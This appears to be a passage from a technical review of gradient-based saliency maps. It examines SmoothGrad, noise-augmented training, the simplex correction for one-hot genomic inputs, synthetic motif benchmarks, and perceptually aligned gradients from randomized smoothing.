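SmoothGrad works on any trained network as it stands. Smilkov and colleagues then asked whether one could instead change the weights so that the maps came out sharper, for situations where legibility is especially important. They tried the old technique of adding noise to the training images, citing Bishop, and compared four combinations for both the MNIST network and Inception:

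- ordinary training, raw gradient
- ordinary training, SmoothGrad
- training with noise, raw gradient
- training with noise, SmoothGrad

Training noise alone gave cleaner maps than ordinary training. Training noise and SmoothGrad together gave the most visually coherent maps of the four, and Smilkov and colleagues wrote that the two effects seemed additive.

Smilkov and colleagues don't give the level of the training noise in the text or the captions. They also don't report the accuracy of the noise-trained networks, whether they trained more than one network of each kind, or any numerical measure of how clean the maps looked. Their description of the effects as "additive" is therefore a judgement by eye on a few pictures. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, a study of adversarial training, used a more systematic test of legibility, in which 65 graduate students each rated 60 maps on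 a five-point scale without being told which network had produced which map.

The missing accuracy figures could matter a good deal, because a network that has learned less may have a simpler gradient, and a cleaner map would then partly reflect a worse classifier. The missing noise level makes it hard to interpret the finding that maps look best with both noises. Suppose training noise with standard deviation σ₁ shrinks a ripple of wavenumber k in the learned function by exp(−k²σ₁²/2), as in the idealised case of evenly spread inputs. SmoothGrad with noise σ₂ shrinks it by a further exp(−k²σ₂²/2). Together they have the same effect as a single noise of size √(σ₁² + σ₂²), so 10% noise in training and 10% in evaluation would be equivalent to about 14% in either alone. If so, the combination looks best simply because it smooths the most, and somewhat stronger SmoothGrad on the ordinary network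 might have looked as good. Ruling this out would require comparing the combination with single noises of matching total strength.

### An example with two features

In that account, the two kinds of noise are interchangeable. This is true for ripples but not in general, as a classifier with only two features shows.

Suppose there are two equally common classes and two features that are Gaussian and independent within each class. Feature one has mean +1 in the first class and −1 in the second, with standard deviation 1 in each. Feature two has means of +0.01 and −0.01, with standard deviation 0.01. The features separate the classes equally well, since each feature's means are one standard deviation from zero, but feature two is a hundred times smaller in scale. In a photograph, feature one might be a broad patch of light and dark, and feature two a faint speckle pattern.

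For a single feature with class means ±μ and standard deviation s, the ideal logit is the logarithm of the ratio of the two class densities:

[(x + μ)² − (x − μ)²] / 2s² = 2μx/s²

Its derivative is 2μ/s², which is 2 for feature one and 200 for feature two at every input, so the map shows feature two a hundred times brighter than feature one.

SmoothGrad does not change this map. The logit is linear, so its gradient is (2, 200) at every noisy copy of the input, and the average is also (2, 200) for any number of copies and any value of σ.

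Training noise has a large effect. It leaves the class means unchanged but raises the variance of each feature from s² to s² + σ², so the ideal logit gradient becomes 2μ/(s² + σ²). The table also gives each feature's typical contribution to the logit (the gradient times the class mean) and the accuracy on clean inputs.

| Training noise | Gradient | Typical contribution to the logit | Accuracy on clean inputs |
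|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 200) | 2 and 2 | 92.1% |
| σ = 0.1 | (1.98, 1.98) | 1.98 and 0.02 | 84.4% |
| σ = 0.5 | (1.6, 0.08) | 1.6 and 0.0008 | 84.1% |

With σ = 0.1, the noise is ten times as large as the differences in feature two and hides them, but it barely affects feature one. The classifier almost stops using feature two. In the map, the speckle goes from a hundred times as bright as the broad patch to equally bright, and with σ = 0.5 it almost disappears.

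The cleaner map accurately describes the noise-trained classifier, but that classifier is less accurate on clean inputs. Feature two was real evidence, and without it the accuracy is close to the 84.1% that feature one achieves alone. Someone who wants to know how the original classifier works would be misled by the new map, because it doesn't show that feature two supplied half of the original classifier's evidence.

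Brightness is also a poor guide to how much either classifier relies on a feature. In the original classifier, feature two is a hundred times brighter than feature one, even though both contribute equally to a typical decision. Training with σ = 0.1 makes them equally bright, but feature one then contributes a hundred times as much. This mismatch arises because a derivative measures the effect of the same small change in each feature, and a change of 0.01 is large for feature two but trivial for feature one.

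In the two-pixel function from the first section, by contrast, the second pixel was bright only because of fast ripples, and evaluation noise removed it from the map without retraining. A real network could have both problems. SmoothGrad can average out speckle that changes from one noisy copy to the next, but not a stable dependence on a faint pattern. Training noise can reduce both. Since SmoothGrad cleans the maps of ordinary networks, much of their speckle must fluctuate in this way. The 2017 pictures can't show how much of the further improvement from training noise came from the network depending less on faint but useful patterns.

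### Competing explanations

Smilkov and colleagues conjectured that fluctuations in the gradient make sensitivity maps noisy. If so, averaging over small perturbations should recover a more meaningful gradient. They called this a plausibility argument and asked for evidence for or against it. They also allowed that SmoothGrad might sharpen maps for other reasons, such as random noise affecting some textures differently from others. Noise of a given size could wipe out a faint texture in the grass but leave the strong outline of an animal intact. The averaged map would then show the outline more clearly even if the gradient had never fluctuated much. They had noticed that smoothing seemed to work better on images with large, nearly uniform areas, and suggested studying the geometry of the score function to find out why.

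Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) found in *NoiseGrad* that noise at the recommended level of 10 to 20% moves many images across the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, and so significantly lowers the network's accuracy. They therefore suspect that SmoothGrad works by sampling the area around this boundary, where the output changes most steeply, as well as by averaging out fluctuations.

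The two-feature example reproduces the accuracy drop. With noise of σ = 0.1 on its inputs, the ordinary classifier falls from 92% to 58% correct, because it multiplies the noise in feature two by 200. The classifier trained with that noise gets 84%. But the example also suggests a limit to the explanation. The gradient of the classifier's logit is no steeper at the boundary than elsewhere, so images near the boundary get no extra weight in the average. They would if the map showed the gradient of the class probability, which is largest at the boundary. In a real network, the boundary could matter for logits too, depending on how they curve.

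Bykov and colleagues also made some of the measurements that were missing in 2017, but only for evaluation noise. They pasted MNIST digits onto random CIFAR-10 photographs, so the background carried no information about the class, and scored the maps in four ways.

| Measure | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Localization: do the brightest pixels lie on the object? | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Faithfulness: do bright pixels affect the output more? | 0.341 | 0.347 |
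| Sensitivity of the map to small input changes (lower is better) | 0.076 | 0.059 |
| Sparseness | 0.63 | 0.53 |

SmoothGrad put more of the brightness on the digit and made the maps more stable, which fits the visual impression from 2017. It also spread the brightness over more pixels. The faithfulness score changed by only 0.005, which is tiny beside the spread of about 0.15 between images. On this test, SmoothGrad made the maps easier to read without making them noticeably more faithful. Their own method, which adds noise to the trained weights instead of the image, did a little better on all four measures, but its faithfulness score of 0.364 is also well within the spread.

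The choice of σ causes a further difficulty, which Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, describe in terms of frequencies. Differentiation favours fast ripples and averaging over noise suppresses them, so the height of a ripple r·sin(kx) in the SmoothGrad map is

r·k·exp(−k²σ²/2)

For ripples of equal height r, this is largest at k = 1/σ. With σ = 0.01 the map emphasises ripples with k near 100, and with σ = 0.1 those with k near 10. So strong noise changes which part of the function the map emphasises, as well as removing speckle. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour prove that in a common variant of SmoothGrad, which averages squared gradients, changing σ can reverse which of two pixels looks more important. They warn against adjusting σ until the map looks as expected. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) describes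 a related trade-off, in which stronger smoothing makes the maps of separately trained networks more alike but moves them further from the plain gradient.

Training with noise still requires choosing σ, but the choice comes earlier and affects the predictions as well as the map. At least the harm from too much training noise can be measured as a loss of accuracy, whereas an unsuitable σ for SmoothGrad doesn't affect the classifier.

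If sharp fluctuations in the score are the problem, one could also penalise them directly. Smilkov and colleagues suggested two penalties for future work. The first, on the size of the partial derivatives, is the gradient penalty that Drucker and Le Cun had used 25 years earlier. The second, on large differences between the derivatives of neighbouring pixels, is meant to make the maps more spatially coherent. The second seems riskier because it would reward a smooth-looking map whatever the reason for its smoothness, and would penalise a network whose reliance really does stop at the sharp edge of an object. Smilkov and colleagues also proposed checking coherence against existing collections of images in which people have outlined the objects. That would measure legibility, but a network that relies on the background would get a low score for an accurate map.

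### Later comparisons

Nobody seems to have published a full repeat of the four-way comparison with stated noise levels and a numerical measure of clarity, but two later papers cover parts of it.

*Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) tests whether noise alone could explain the benefits of adversarial training. It compares maps from EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier, after ordinary training, training with Gaussian noise and adversarial training on ten ImageNet classes. Gaussian noise gave less noisy maps than ordinary training, but they looked much worse than those from adversarial training. This supports the 2017 finding on another type of network, but with the same weaknesses, since the comparison is by eye and the noise level isn't specified. When SmoothGrad and similar methods were applied to the adversarially trained networks,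 they improved the maps only slightly, because the maps were already clean, though the combination still gave the most coherent pictures. If training noise works in a similar way, its benefits would overlap with those of evaluation noise.

In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) came closest to the original design, but they measured faithfulness instead of clarity. They trained one ResNet-18 network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and another on images with Gaussian noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 decibels, meaning the standard deviation of the noise was about 56% of the typical size of the signal. Accuracy on validation images was 84% for the ordinary network and 70% for the noise-trained one. The 2017 paper does not report whether training with noise lowered accuracy, though its noise may have been much weaker.

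They then ranked six explanation methods on each network, including the raw gradient and SmoothGrad, using three tests. Deletion replaces the pixels that a map marks as most important with the average colour, and accuracy should fall quickly if the map is good. Insertion starts from a blank image and restores the most important pixels first, so a good map should make accuracy rise quickly. Their own test, EvalAttAI, repeatedly adds a scaled-down copy of the map to the image without removing any pixels, and the map counts as faithful if this lowers accuracy quickly. The table gives each method's rank.

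| Test | Ordinary network: raw gradient | Ordinary network: SmoothGrad | Noise-trained network: raw gradient | Noise-trained network: SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Insertion | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| EvalAttAI | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

On both networks, SmoothGrad scores better than the raw gradient on Deletion and worse on Insertion. Nielsen and colleagues take such contradictions as a sign that neither test is reliable, because both tests feed the network images with abrupt gaps, unlike those it was trained on.

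In their own test, the ranking of the methods depends on the training. SmoothGrad comes first on the ordinary network, and the raw gradient comes first on the noise-trained one. This is what we would expect if training noise had already removed most of the fluctuations. For very small steps, no direction can change a score faster than its gradient, so SmoothGrad can do better only if the steps are long enough for the gradient to change along the way. On a smoother network, the raw gradient stays accurate over longer steps, and SmoothGrad loses its advantage. However, the methods only swap first and second place on one data set, and the ranks don't show how large the gap was. The ranks also compare methods only within one network, so they can't show which of the four combinations gives the most faithful map.

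*SAM* (2020), a study of how sensitive explanation methods are to their settings, gives another reason to doubt that the two effects simply add. It compared SmoothGrad maps made with σ = 0.2 to maps made with 0.1 and 0.3. As σ increased, the maps became noisier on an ordinary ResNet but smoother on a version trained to be robust to altered inputs. With unlimited samples, more noise should always give a smoother map, so the limited number of samples is probably the cause. An ordinary network handles very noisy images badly, and its gradients on them probably vary so much that an average of a few dozen is still mostly random. A network trained on noisy images has learned to handle them, so its gradients should vary less and the same number of samples should give a clearer average. If so, the combination may have looked best in 2017 partly because training noise made SmoothGrad itself work better.

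## DNA and protein sequences, where maps can be checked against known answers

With DNA and protein sequences, an experimenter can create synthetic data, choosing which letters determine the class, and then score a sensitivity map on how well it highlights those letters. The 2017 pictures couldn't show whether training noise had made the maps more accurate, because nobody knows which pixels a photograph classifier should depend on.

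### Planting the answer

DNA is a string built from four kinds of nucleotide, written A, C, G and T. Proteins called transcription factors help switch genes on and off by attaching to short patterns in the string, called motifs, typically about a dozen letters long. Biologists train networks to predict whether a particular factor will attach to a sequence, and use sensitivity maps to see whether the networks have found the motif.

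The motifs in real DNA are only partly known, so *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes a test on artificial sequences of 200 letters. Positive sequences contained both GATA and CAGATG, negative ones contained only one of the two, and the remaining letters were random. The planted motifs are an imperfect answer key, because a given four-letter pattern also appears by chance about 0.8 times in 200 random letters. Most of the network's mistakes involved such chance patterns, and a map that correctly highlighted an accidental GATA would be marked wrong. Software such as *inMOTIFin* now automates the planting and lets the experimenter control the background letters.

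In *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023) used a harder version with 20,000 sequences, also of 200 letters. Each positive sequence contained three to five motifs from a pool for five transcription factors. The negative sequences drew on a larger pool with 100 background motifs, so the network had to recognise combinations. One of their scores, the AUROC, is the probability that a random letter inside a planted motif has a higher value in the map than a random letter outside. A map no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

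However, a faithful map has to show what the network responds to, which may not be the planted motif. *Identifying regularization schemes that make feature attributions faithful*, a 2023 workshop paper by Adebayo, Stanton and colleagues, distinguishes whether the map matches what the network responds to from whether the network responds to what determines the class. If a network ignores a planted motif, a faithful map will be dark there and get a low score. The score therefore measures faithfulness only if the experimenter has checked that the network uses the motif.

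### Letters as numbers

A network needs numbers as input, so researchers use one-hot coding to turn each DNA letter into four numbers. A becomes (1, 0, 0, 0), C becomes (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. A sequence of 200 letters becomes 800 numbers, so the input gradient has 800 entries. Many researchers keep only the derivative for the letter present at each position. This is the same as multiplying the gradient by the input, since the other three inputs at that position are zero.

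Training noise adds an independent random value to each of the four numbers, so an A might become (1.2, −0.3, 0.1, 0.4), which does not represent any letter. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2023) tried a range of noise levels in *EvoAug*, a package of methods for altering training sequences, and chose σ = 0.3. At that level, the largest of the four noisy numbers still marks the right letter about 97% of the time, and at σ = 0.1 it almost always does.

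Noise can hide faint but useful patterns in photographs, as it did in the previous section's two-feature example, where the classifier lost accuracy. One-hot encoding gives every letter in a sequence the same magnitude, so weak noise hides none of them. A sequence network can therefore, in principle, become insensitive to weak noise without losing any useful information.

### Depth, accuracy and regularization

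In *Robust Neural Networks are More Interpretable for Genomics* (2019), Koo, Qian and colleagues tested training noise on synthetic DNA. Deeper networks classified new sequences better, but their maps recovered the planted motifs less well. Conventional regularization, random noise in the training data and adversarial training all improved the maps, most of all on small data sets. This fits Reed and Marks' account of noise, since a small training set leaves larger gaps between examples for noise to fill.

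It is less clear why depth should harm the maps. Balduzzi and colleagues' result on shattered gradients suggests one reason, at least for untrained networks. Another possible reason comes from *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks* (Koo and Eddy, 2019), which examined first-layer filters, the small pattern detectors that a network slides along the sequence. The filters learned fragments of motifs when later layers could assemble the pieces, and whole motifs when the design prevented this. The study covered filters rather than gradients, so it only hints at what happens in a map.

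The conflict between accuracy and map quality may not be general. In *Towards Trustworthy Explanations with Gradient-Based Attribution Methods*, Labelson, Tripathy and Koo (2021) tested a range of regularization methods, again on synthetic DNA, and found no clear trade-off, though better predictions didn't imply better maps. Conventional regularization, when properly tuned, did about as well in both accuracy and map quality as more elaborate methods such as manifold mixup, which trains a network on blends of its internal representations of different examples.

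If a network trained with noise is compared with one that has no regularization or badly tuned regularization, the noise may seem responsible for an improvement that other methods would also have given. The difference may also be due to chance. Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues note in *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics* that the amount of spurious importance in maps varies from model to model, so comparing one network trained with noise to one trained without it gives only weak evidence of what the noise does.

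### Proteins with a decoy

Adebayo and colleagues compared input noise with two standard regularization methods and with adversarial training. They also made sure they knew what each network responded to.

The sequences were 40 amino acids long. In the "helix" task, a sequence was positive if it contained a run of at least six letters from the set V, I, Y, F, W and L. The other positions held random letters from outside the set. Every sequence, positive or negative, also contained a six-letter decoy in which letters from the set alternated with others. Two further tasks, "turn" and "sheet", used different sets of letters.

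They accepted a network only if it classified test sequences almost perfectly and did equally well after they removed the decoy. A faithful map should therefore be bright on the run and dark on the decoy. They scored each map by Precision@k, the fraction of its k highest-ranked positions that lie in the run, where k is the length of the run. A random ranking of 40 positions would score 0.15 on average for a run of six.

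They trained five networks for each setting and scored 50 test sequences. The table gives the results for their convolutional network on the helix, turn and sheet tasks, in that order. The integrated gradients method averages the gradient along a line from a baseline input to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two inputs.

| Training method | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
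|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.41, 0.43, 0.45 | 0.44, 0.42, 0.47 | 0.86, 0.83, 0.83 |
| Dropout | 0.39, 0.32, 0.32 | 0.86, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.89, 0.81, 0.81 |
| Weight decay | 0.45, 0.52, 0.50 | 0.85, 0.51, 0.50 | 0.86, 0.88, 0.86 |
| Noise, low | 0.81, 0.82, 0.79 | 0.80, 0.77, 0.84 | 0.85, 0.84, 0.87 |
| Noise, medium | 0.81, 0.82, 0.79 | 0.99, 0.77, 0.84 | 0.85, 0.84, 0.87 |
| Adversarial | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.89, 0.89, 0.89 |

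Training with input noise almost doubled the precision of the raw gradient, while dropout (switching off random units during training) and weight decay did little for it. Applying SmoothGrad to the ordinary network hardly helped. So in this test, SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy copies of the input could not replace training with noise, and it left most of the false brightness in place.

The figures need some caution. In the published table, which also covers a fourth method, the two noise rows match in eleven of twelve entries, and the low and medium adversarial settings match in all twelve. This is odd for networks trained separately, and it means the table can't be used to judge how the noise level matters. Elsewhere, Adebayo and colleagues report 0.12 for the ordinary network's raw gradient and 0.09 for SmoothGrad, roughly what chance would give, without explaining the difference from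 0.41 and 0.44. They also write that neither dropout nor weight decay gave a meaningful improvement, although both raised SmoothGrad to about 0.85 on the helix task.

They present noise as an alternative to adversarial training that avoids its loss of accuracy. Their evidence for that loss comes from ImageNet, where they cite 71% accuracy for a robust classifier and 80.4% for an ordinary one. On the protein tasks, adversarial training kept perfect accuracy up to a perturbation of 0.09 and gave better maps than noise did. They tried noise variances of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 (standard deviations of about 0.1, 0.32 and 0.71) and looked for the strongest setting that still gave perfect test accuracy. Accuracy was therefore as much a condition for inclusion in the comparison as a result of it. It is plausible that noise reduces accuracy less than adversarial training does on proteins, but these experiments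 don't establish that.

They also tried a real task with 36,000 sequences, predicting whether variants of an antibody would bind to their target. To align the antibodies with a standard numbering scheme, they inserted gap symbols, which don't directly affect binding. The ordinary network's gradient was large across the gaps, while the gradients of networks trained with noise or adversarially were small there. The evidence is a picture of a few maps. Since the sequences were all variants of one antibody, the gaps were probably in much the same places every time, so ordinary training would have had no data on how the network should respond if they changed.

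### Gradients that point off the simplex

Changing Adebayo and colleagues' decoy did not affect the network's output, yet the ordinary network's gradient was large there. One-hot coding may explain this, as Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo worked out for DNA.

The four numbers at each position are never negative and always add up to one. Points that meet these conditions form a flat three-dimensional shape in four-dimensional space, called a simplex, with one letter at each corner. All the training and test data lie on the simplex, so the network's accuracy doesn't depend on how its output changes as an input leaves it. Ordinary training therefore leaves that behaviour more or less arbitrary, but the gradient still includes it.

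The correction removes the part of the gradient that points straight off the simplex. That direction is n = ½(1, 1, 1, 1), since increasing all four numbers equally changes their sum as fast as possible. If G is the gradient at one position and μ is the mean of its four entries, then G·n = 2μ, and the part along n is

(G·n)n = μ(1, 1, 1, 1)

So the correction is just to subtract the mean from each entry. The table applies it to two made-up positions, both containing the letter A.

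| | A | C | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background position, raw gradient | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Background position, corrected | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Motif position, raw gradient | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Motif position, corrected | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A map of the letters present would show the background position at 5 and the motif position at 3, so the background position would wrongly appear brighter. After the correction, the background position falls to 0 and the motif position stays at 3.

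The correction preserves the predicted effects of mutations. Replacing A with G at the background position lowers the first number by one and raises the third by one, so the gradient predicts a change of 6 − 5 = 1 in the output. The corrected gradient also predicts a change of 1 − 0 = 1. The predicted effect of replacing one letter with another depends only on the difference between their entries, which doesn't change when the same number is subtracted from all four. Replacements at the background position have predicted effects of at most 1, whereas any replacement at the motif position lowers the output by 4.

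Whether the uncorrected map is wrong depends on which change it should describe. Adebayo and colleagues define faithfulness by setting a feature to zero. Deleting the A this way turns (1, 0, 0, 0) into (0, 0, 0, 0), which is not on the simplex, and the raw derivative of 5 is the right prediction for that change. But no DNA molecule has an empty position like this, so the corrected value is the relevant one for questions about mutations.

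Majdandzic and colleagues measured the angle between gradients and the simplex. In the example, this angle is 82° for the background gradient and zero for the motif gradient. In a deep network trained on the synthetic sequences, it exceeded 30° at about 20 to 40% of positions, 45° at 10 to 20% and 60° at 5 to 15%. Gradients pointing in random directions in four dimensions would exceed these thresholds at about 39%, 18% and 6% of positions, so over the whole sequence the alignment is not much better than chance. This may be because most positions are background, where there is little for the network to learn. Majdandzic and colleagues took the distribution's peak at zero as a sign that the learned function mostly aligns with the simplex, but this seems too generous because random directions would also produce a peak at zero.

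The correction consistently improved the scores of all four methods they tried, including the raw gradient and SmoothGrad, across 50 training runs for each network design. For real DNA the correct map isn't known, so they compared against the average map of 50 networks, and the correction again improved the maps at positions with large angles. They stress that the correction can't remove speckle caused by erratic behaviour along the simplex. In silico mutagenesis, which replaces each letter in turn and records the change in output, doesn't need the correction because every sequence it tests lies on the simplex.

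Training with noise deals with the same problem in the network itself, because noisy inputs lie off the simplex and the network has to give the right answer there too. The shrinkage factor v/(v + σ²) from Bishop's linear case gives a rough estimate of the effect. The data have no variance off the simplex (v = 0), so any amount of noise removes the off-simplex part of the gradient. Along the simplex, v is 0.25 if the four letters are equally common, so the weights keep 96% of their size with σ = 0.1 and 74% with σ = 0.3. Without noise, nothing shrinks the off-simplex part. Majdandzic and colleagues found that larger random starting weights led to larger off-simplex gradients, as expected if much of that part is left over from the start of training.

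Adebayo and colleagues do not report applying the correction, so it is unclear how much of their improvement from training noise could have come from a simple subtraction instead. The missing correction might also explain some of the success of integrated gradients on their ordinary networks. If the baseline is all zeros, that method keeps only the derivative for the letter present and discards those for the absent letters, so comparing it with a raw gradient that includes them would not be quite fair.

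### The effect on mutations

Shrinking the useful part of the gradient can make a network worse at predicting the effects of mutations. Lee and colleagues trained networks to predict which stretches of DNA are accessible in 161 cell types, then compared the networks' predictions with laboratory measurements from experiments that changed the letters of 15 regulatory elements one at a time. Networks tested straight after training with Gaussian noise did poorly, as did networks trained on sequences with random mutations. They attribute this to both methods making the function locally flat, which reduces the effect of changing a single letter.

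Their score was a correlation, which wouldn't change if every predicted effect shrank by the same factor, so the noise must have shrunk some effects more than others or distorted them in some other way. A map from such a network might show the motifs clearly but be wrong about which letters within them matter most.

Five more training passes through the original sequences, without noise, solved the problem. After this fine-tuning, the networks trained with noise predicted mutation effects better than networks trained without it. The off-simplex speckle probably doesn't return during fine-tuning, since training on clean data puts little pressure on the network to restore it, but Lee and colleagues did not test this. On another task, predicting how strongly fruit-fly DNA switches on genes, they did find that fine-tuned networks gave maps with clearer motifs and less speckle. Those networks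 had trained with several kinds of alteration besides noise, and the maps included the simplex correction, so noise can explain only part of the improvement. As in the 2019 experiments, small data sets gained most from the altered training sequences, but there the gain was in prediction.

### Recommendations from 2025 and 2026

Recent work focuses more on how researchers test maps than on finding a single best one. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 3,575 genomics papers with the help of a language model and found that 86% used only one explanation method. Nearly half checked the results by eye, and most showed one to three successful examples. When Zhou and colleagues ran five methods on the same trained networks, the average rank correlation between any two methods was below 0.4.

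They recommend using at least three methods of different kinds, comparing the results with random importance scores and shuffled sequences, and reporting results for the whole test set instead of chosen examples. They recommend masking tests next, and laboratory experiments last. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) also recommends combining methods, and lists the simplex correction among the remedies for unstable gradients. It warns that a network can predict well on held-out DNA even when its function is too rough for its gradients to be reliable.

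Researchers can also plant known answers in real data. Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, trained networks to predict height from more than half a million genetic variants in about 300,000 people. They added 400 artificial variants with known effects to test how many a method would find. In another run, they added a shuffled copy of every real variant to measure how often a method picked these useless copies.

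SmoothGrad raised the share of artificial variants among the top 1% by about 0.16 on average, but the gain varied widely between methods. For variants that matter only when a person has two copies, the share rose from 0.01 to 0.24 with integrated gradients, but only from 0.15 to 0.16 with the plain gradient. The plain gradient had the best overall score. Integrated gradients multiplies by the difference from the most common genotype, which is zero for most people at most variants, and added noise makes it non-zero. The benefit may therefore have come largely from undoing that multiplication rather than from smoothing a rough function.

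A raw score also means little without its chance level. Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, consider a common test that finds the brightest stretch of the map, as long as the motif, and measures its overlap with the real one. For a motif of length L in a window of N letters, the expected overlap by chance is L/(N − L + 1). With a window of 512, that is 0.020 for a motif of 10 letters and 0.038 for one of 19. They subtract the chance level π from the score s and rescale:

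adjusted score = (s − π)/(1 − π)

With π = 0.15, this adjustment lowers the raw gradient's score on Adebayo and colleagues' helix task from 0.41 to 0.31 under ordinary training, and from 0.81 to 0.78 under training with input noise.

Han and Kim repeated part of Zhou and colleagues' experiment on networks they had trained themselves. For two transcription factors, SP1 and TBP, the maps highlighted the motif no more often than chance. Zhou and colleagues had counted this as a failure of the explanation methods, but the networks had apparently not learned the motif. The TBP network gave an average score of 0.745 to real binding sites and 0.983 to completely random sequences. Simple counts of short letter combinations separated the classes almost as well as the networks did, so a faithful map need not highlight the motif. Han and Kim recommend testing the network on shuffled sequences before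 computing any map, because if it scores those as highly as the originals, it doesn't need the motif for its predictions.

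## Generating images from the gradients of noise-trained classifiers

Photographs have no planted motifs to check a map against, but researchers can test the gradient by using it to change the picture. The gradient of the "terrier" logit is a direction in which to change the picture to raise that logit. If it contains recognisable parts of a terrier, many small steps along it should make a terrier appear. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned. The test measures legibility rather than faithfulness, but it is stricter than looking at a single map because consistent speckle in the gradient also builds up in the picture.

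### Drawing with a smoothed classifier

An ordinary network fails this test because following its gradient gives a grainy version of the starting photograph. Earlier in 2019, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues had shown that networks pass the test after adversarial training, in which inputs are changed slightly to raise the network's error as much as possible within a set limit. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, asked whether training with Gaussian noise would also enable networks to pass.

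They used randomized smoothing, a defence against altered inputs that classifies an image by a network's average output over many noisy copies. The network being averaged, called the base network, had itself trained on noisy images. Smoothing comes with a guarantee. If the two largest average class probabilities are p₁ and p₂, no change to the image shorter than

(σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

can alter the predicted class. Here Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the Gaussian curve, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the guaranteed distance is 0.64.

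The base network was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Kaur and colleagues started from a photograph, chose a target class, and took 300 steps to raise that class's average logit over noisy copies of the image (σ = 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1). Each step averaged gradients over 20 fresh noise samples, so it followed a SmoothGrad map with the signs kept. They limited the total change to a Euclidean length of 40, which is about 0.1 per value if spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a standard ImageNet picture. That limit is about 60 times the guaranteed distance in the example above, so the guarantee doesn't cover the finished pictures.

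Images generated with the smoothed network or an adversarially trained network showed coherent features of the target class, but those generated with the ordinary network did not. Kaur and colleagues also generated images by starting from random ones that matched only the average and the correlations of the pixels in a class. The results resembled the class locally but were often incoherent as a whole. For example, one image of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes.

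With noise of σ = 1, the gradient steps tended to produce a single instance of the target class, while with σ = 0.25 they scattered its features over the image. Stronger noise also makes a smoothed classifier less accurate, so the least accurate of these classifiers produced the most coherent images.

Kaur and colleagues took their results as support for the idea that robust classifiers in general have perceptually aligned gradients. One of their own checks makes this less convincing. When they replaced the base network with one that was also adversarially trained, which makes the smoothed classifier considerably more robust, they saw no large difference in the images. All of these comparisons were made by eye.

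### Noise in training or noise in evaluation

The smoothed network used noise both in training and in generating images. The ordinary network, which serves as the σ = 0 case in the comparison of noise levels, used noise in neither. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary network that generates images with noisy copies, or a noise-trained network that generates images without noisy copies.

In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) argue that the pictures result from training rather than from averaging over noisy copies. They point out that Kaur and colleagues also tried a single noise sample per step, and the pictures were only slightly less developed (a terrier had fewer ears, for example). If averaging were the cause, they reason, one copy should not have been enough.

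But taking 300 steps with fresh noise also averages over the noise. If every step has a length of 0.7, the step size that Kaur and colleagues list, travelling a distance of 40 takes at least 58 steps. By the same square-root rule as for SmoothGrad's samples, that many steps shrink the random part of the gradient about 7.6-fold relative to the rest. Averaging 20 samples within one step shrinks it 4.5-fold. The single-sample pictures therefore involved plenty of averaging, so they don't rule out evaluation noise as a cause.

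A better reason to think that training noise was necessary is that an ordinary network classifies very noisy images badly. Noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 194 in a picture of this size, nearly five times the limit on the drawing itself, so averaging an ordinary network's gradients over such images would describe a function that barely recognises anything. Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, note that smoothed classifiers perform well only if the base network has trained on noisy images. They also prove that training with noise brings no benefit for some data distributions, and describe others for which it does. Photographs seem to be among the latter. Measurements on CIFAR-10 networks address more directly whether training noise is sufficient without evaluation noise.

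### The gradient of an ideal noise-trained classifier

Bishop's calculation assumes weak noise, so it is unreliable at σ = 0.5. *Classification-Denoising Networks* (Thiry and Guth, 2024) derives an exact result for strong noise, but only for an ideal classifier. The derivation uses a formula that statisticians have known since the 1950s.

Let x be a clean image, and let z = x + ε be the image after adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. A classifier trained on noisy images with cross-entropy has the lowest possible error when its output equals p(c|z), the true probability of class c given the noisy image. By Bayes' rule this is p(z|c)p(c)/p(z). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and p(c) drops out of the gradient because it doesn't depend on the image:

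∇ log p(c|z) = ∇ log p(z|c) − ∇ log p(z)

Each term on the right is a score, meaning the gradient of a log probability density with respect to the input. The first is the score for noisy images of class c, and the second is for all noisy images.

Adding noise blurs the density of the data, in the sense that every clean image becomes a Gaussian cloud of possible noisy ones. So p(z) is proportional to the average, over all clean images x, of

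exp(−|z − x|² / 2σ²)

Differentiating this with respect to z multiplies it by (x − z)/σ². The score divides the derivative of p(z) by p(z) itself, which turns the sum into a weighted average of (x − z)/σ². The weight of each clean image is the probability that it was the one behind z. Therefore

∇ log p(z) = (E[x|z] − z)/σ²

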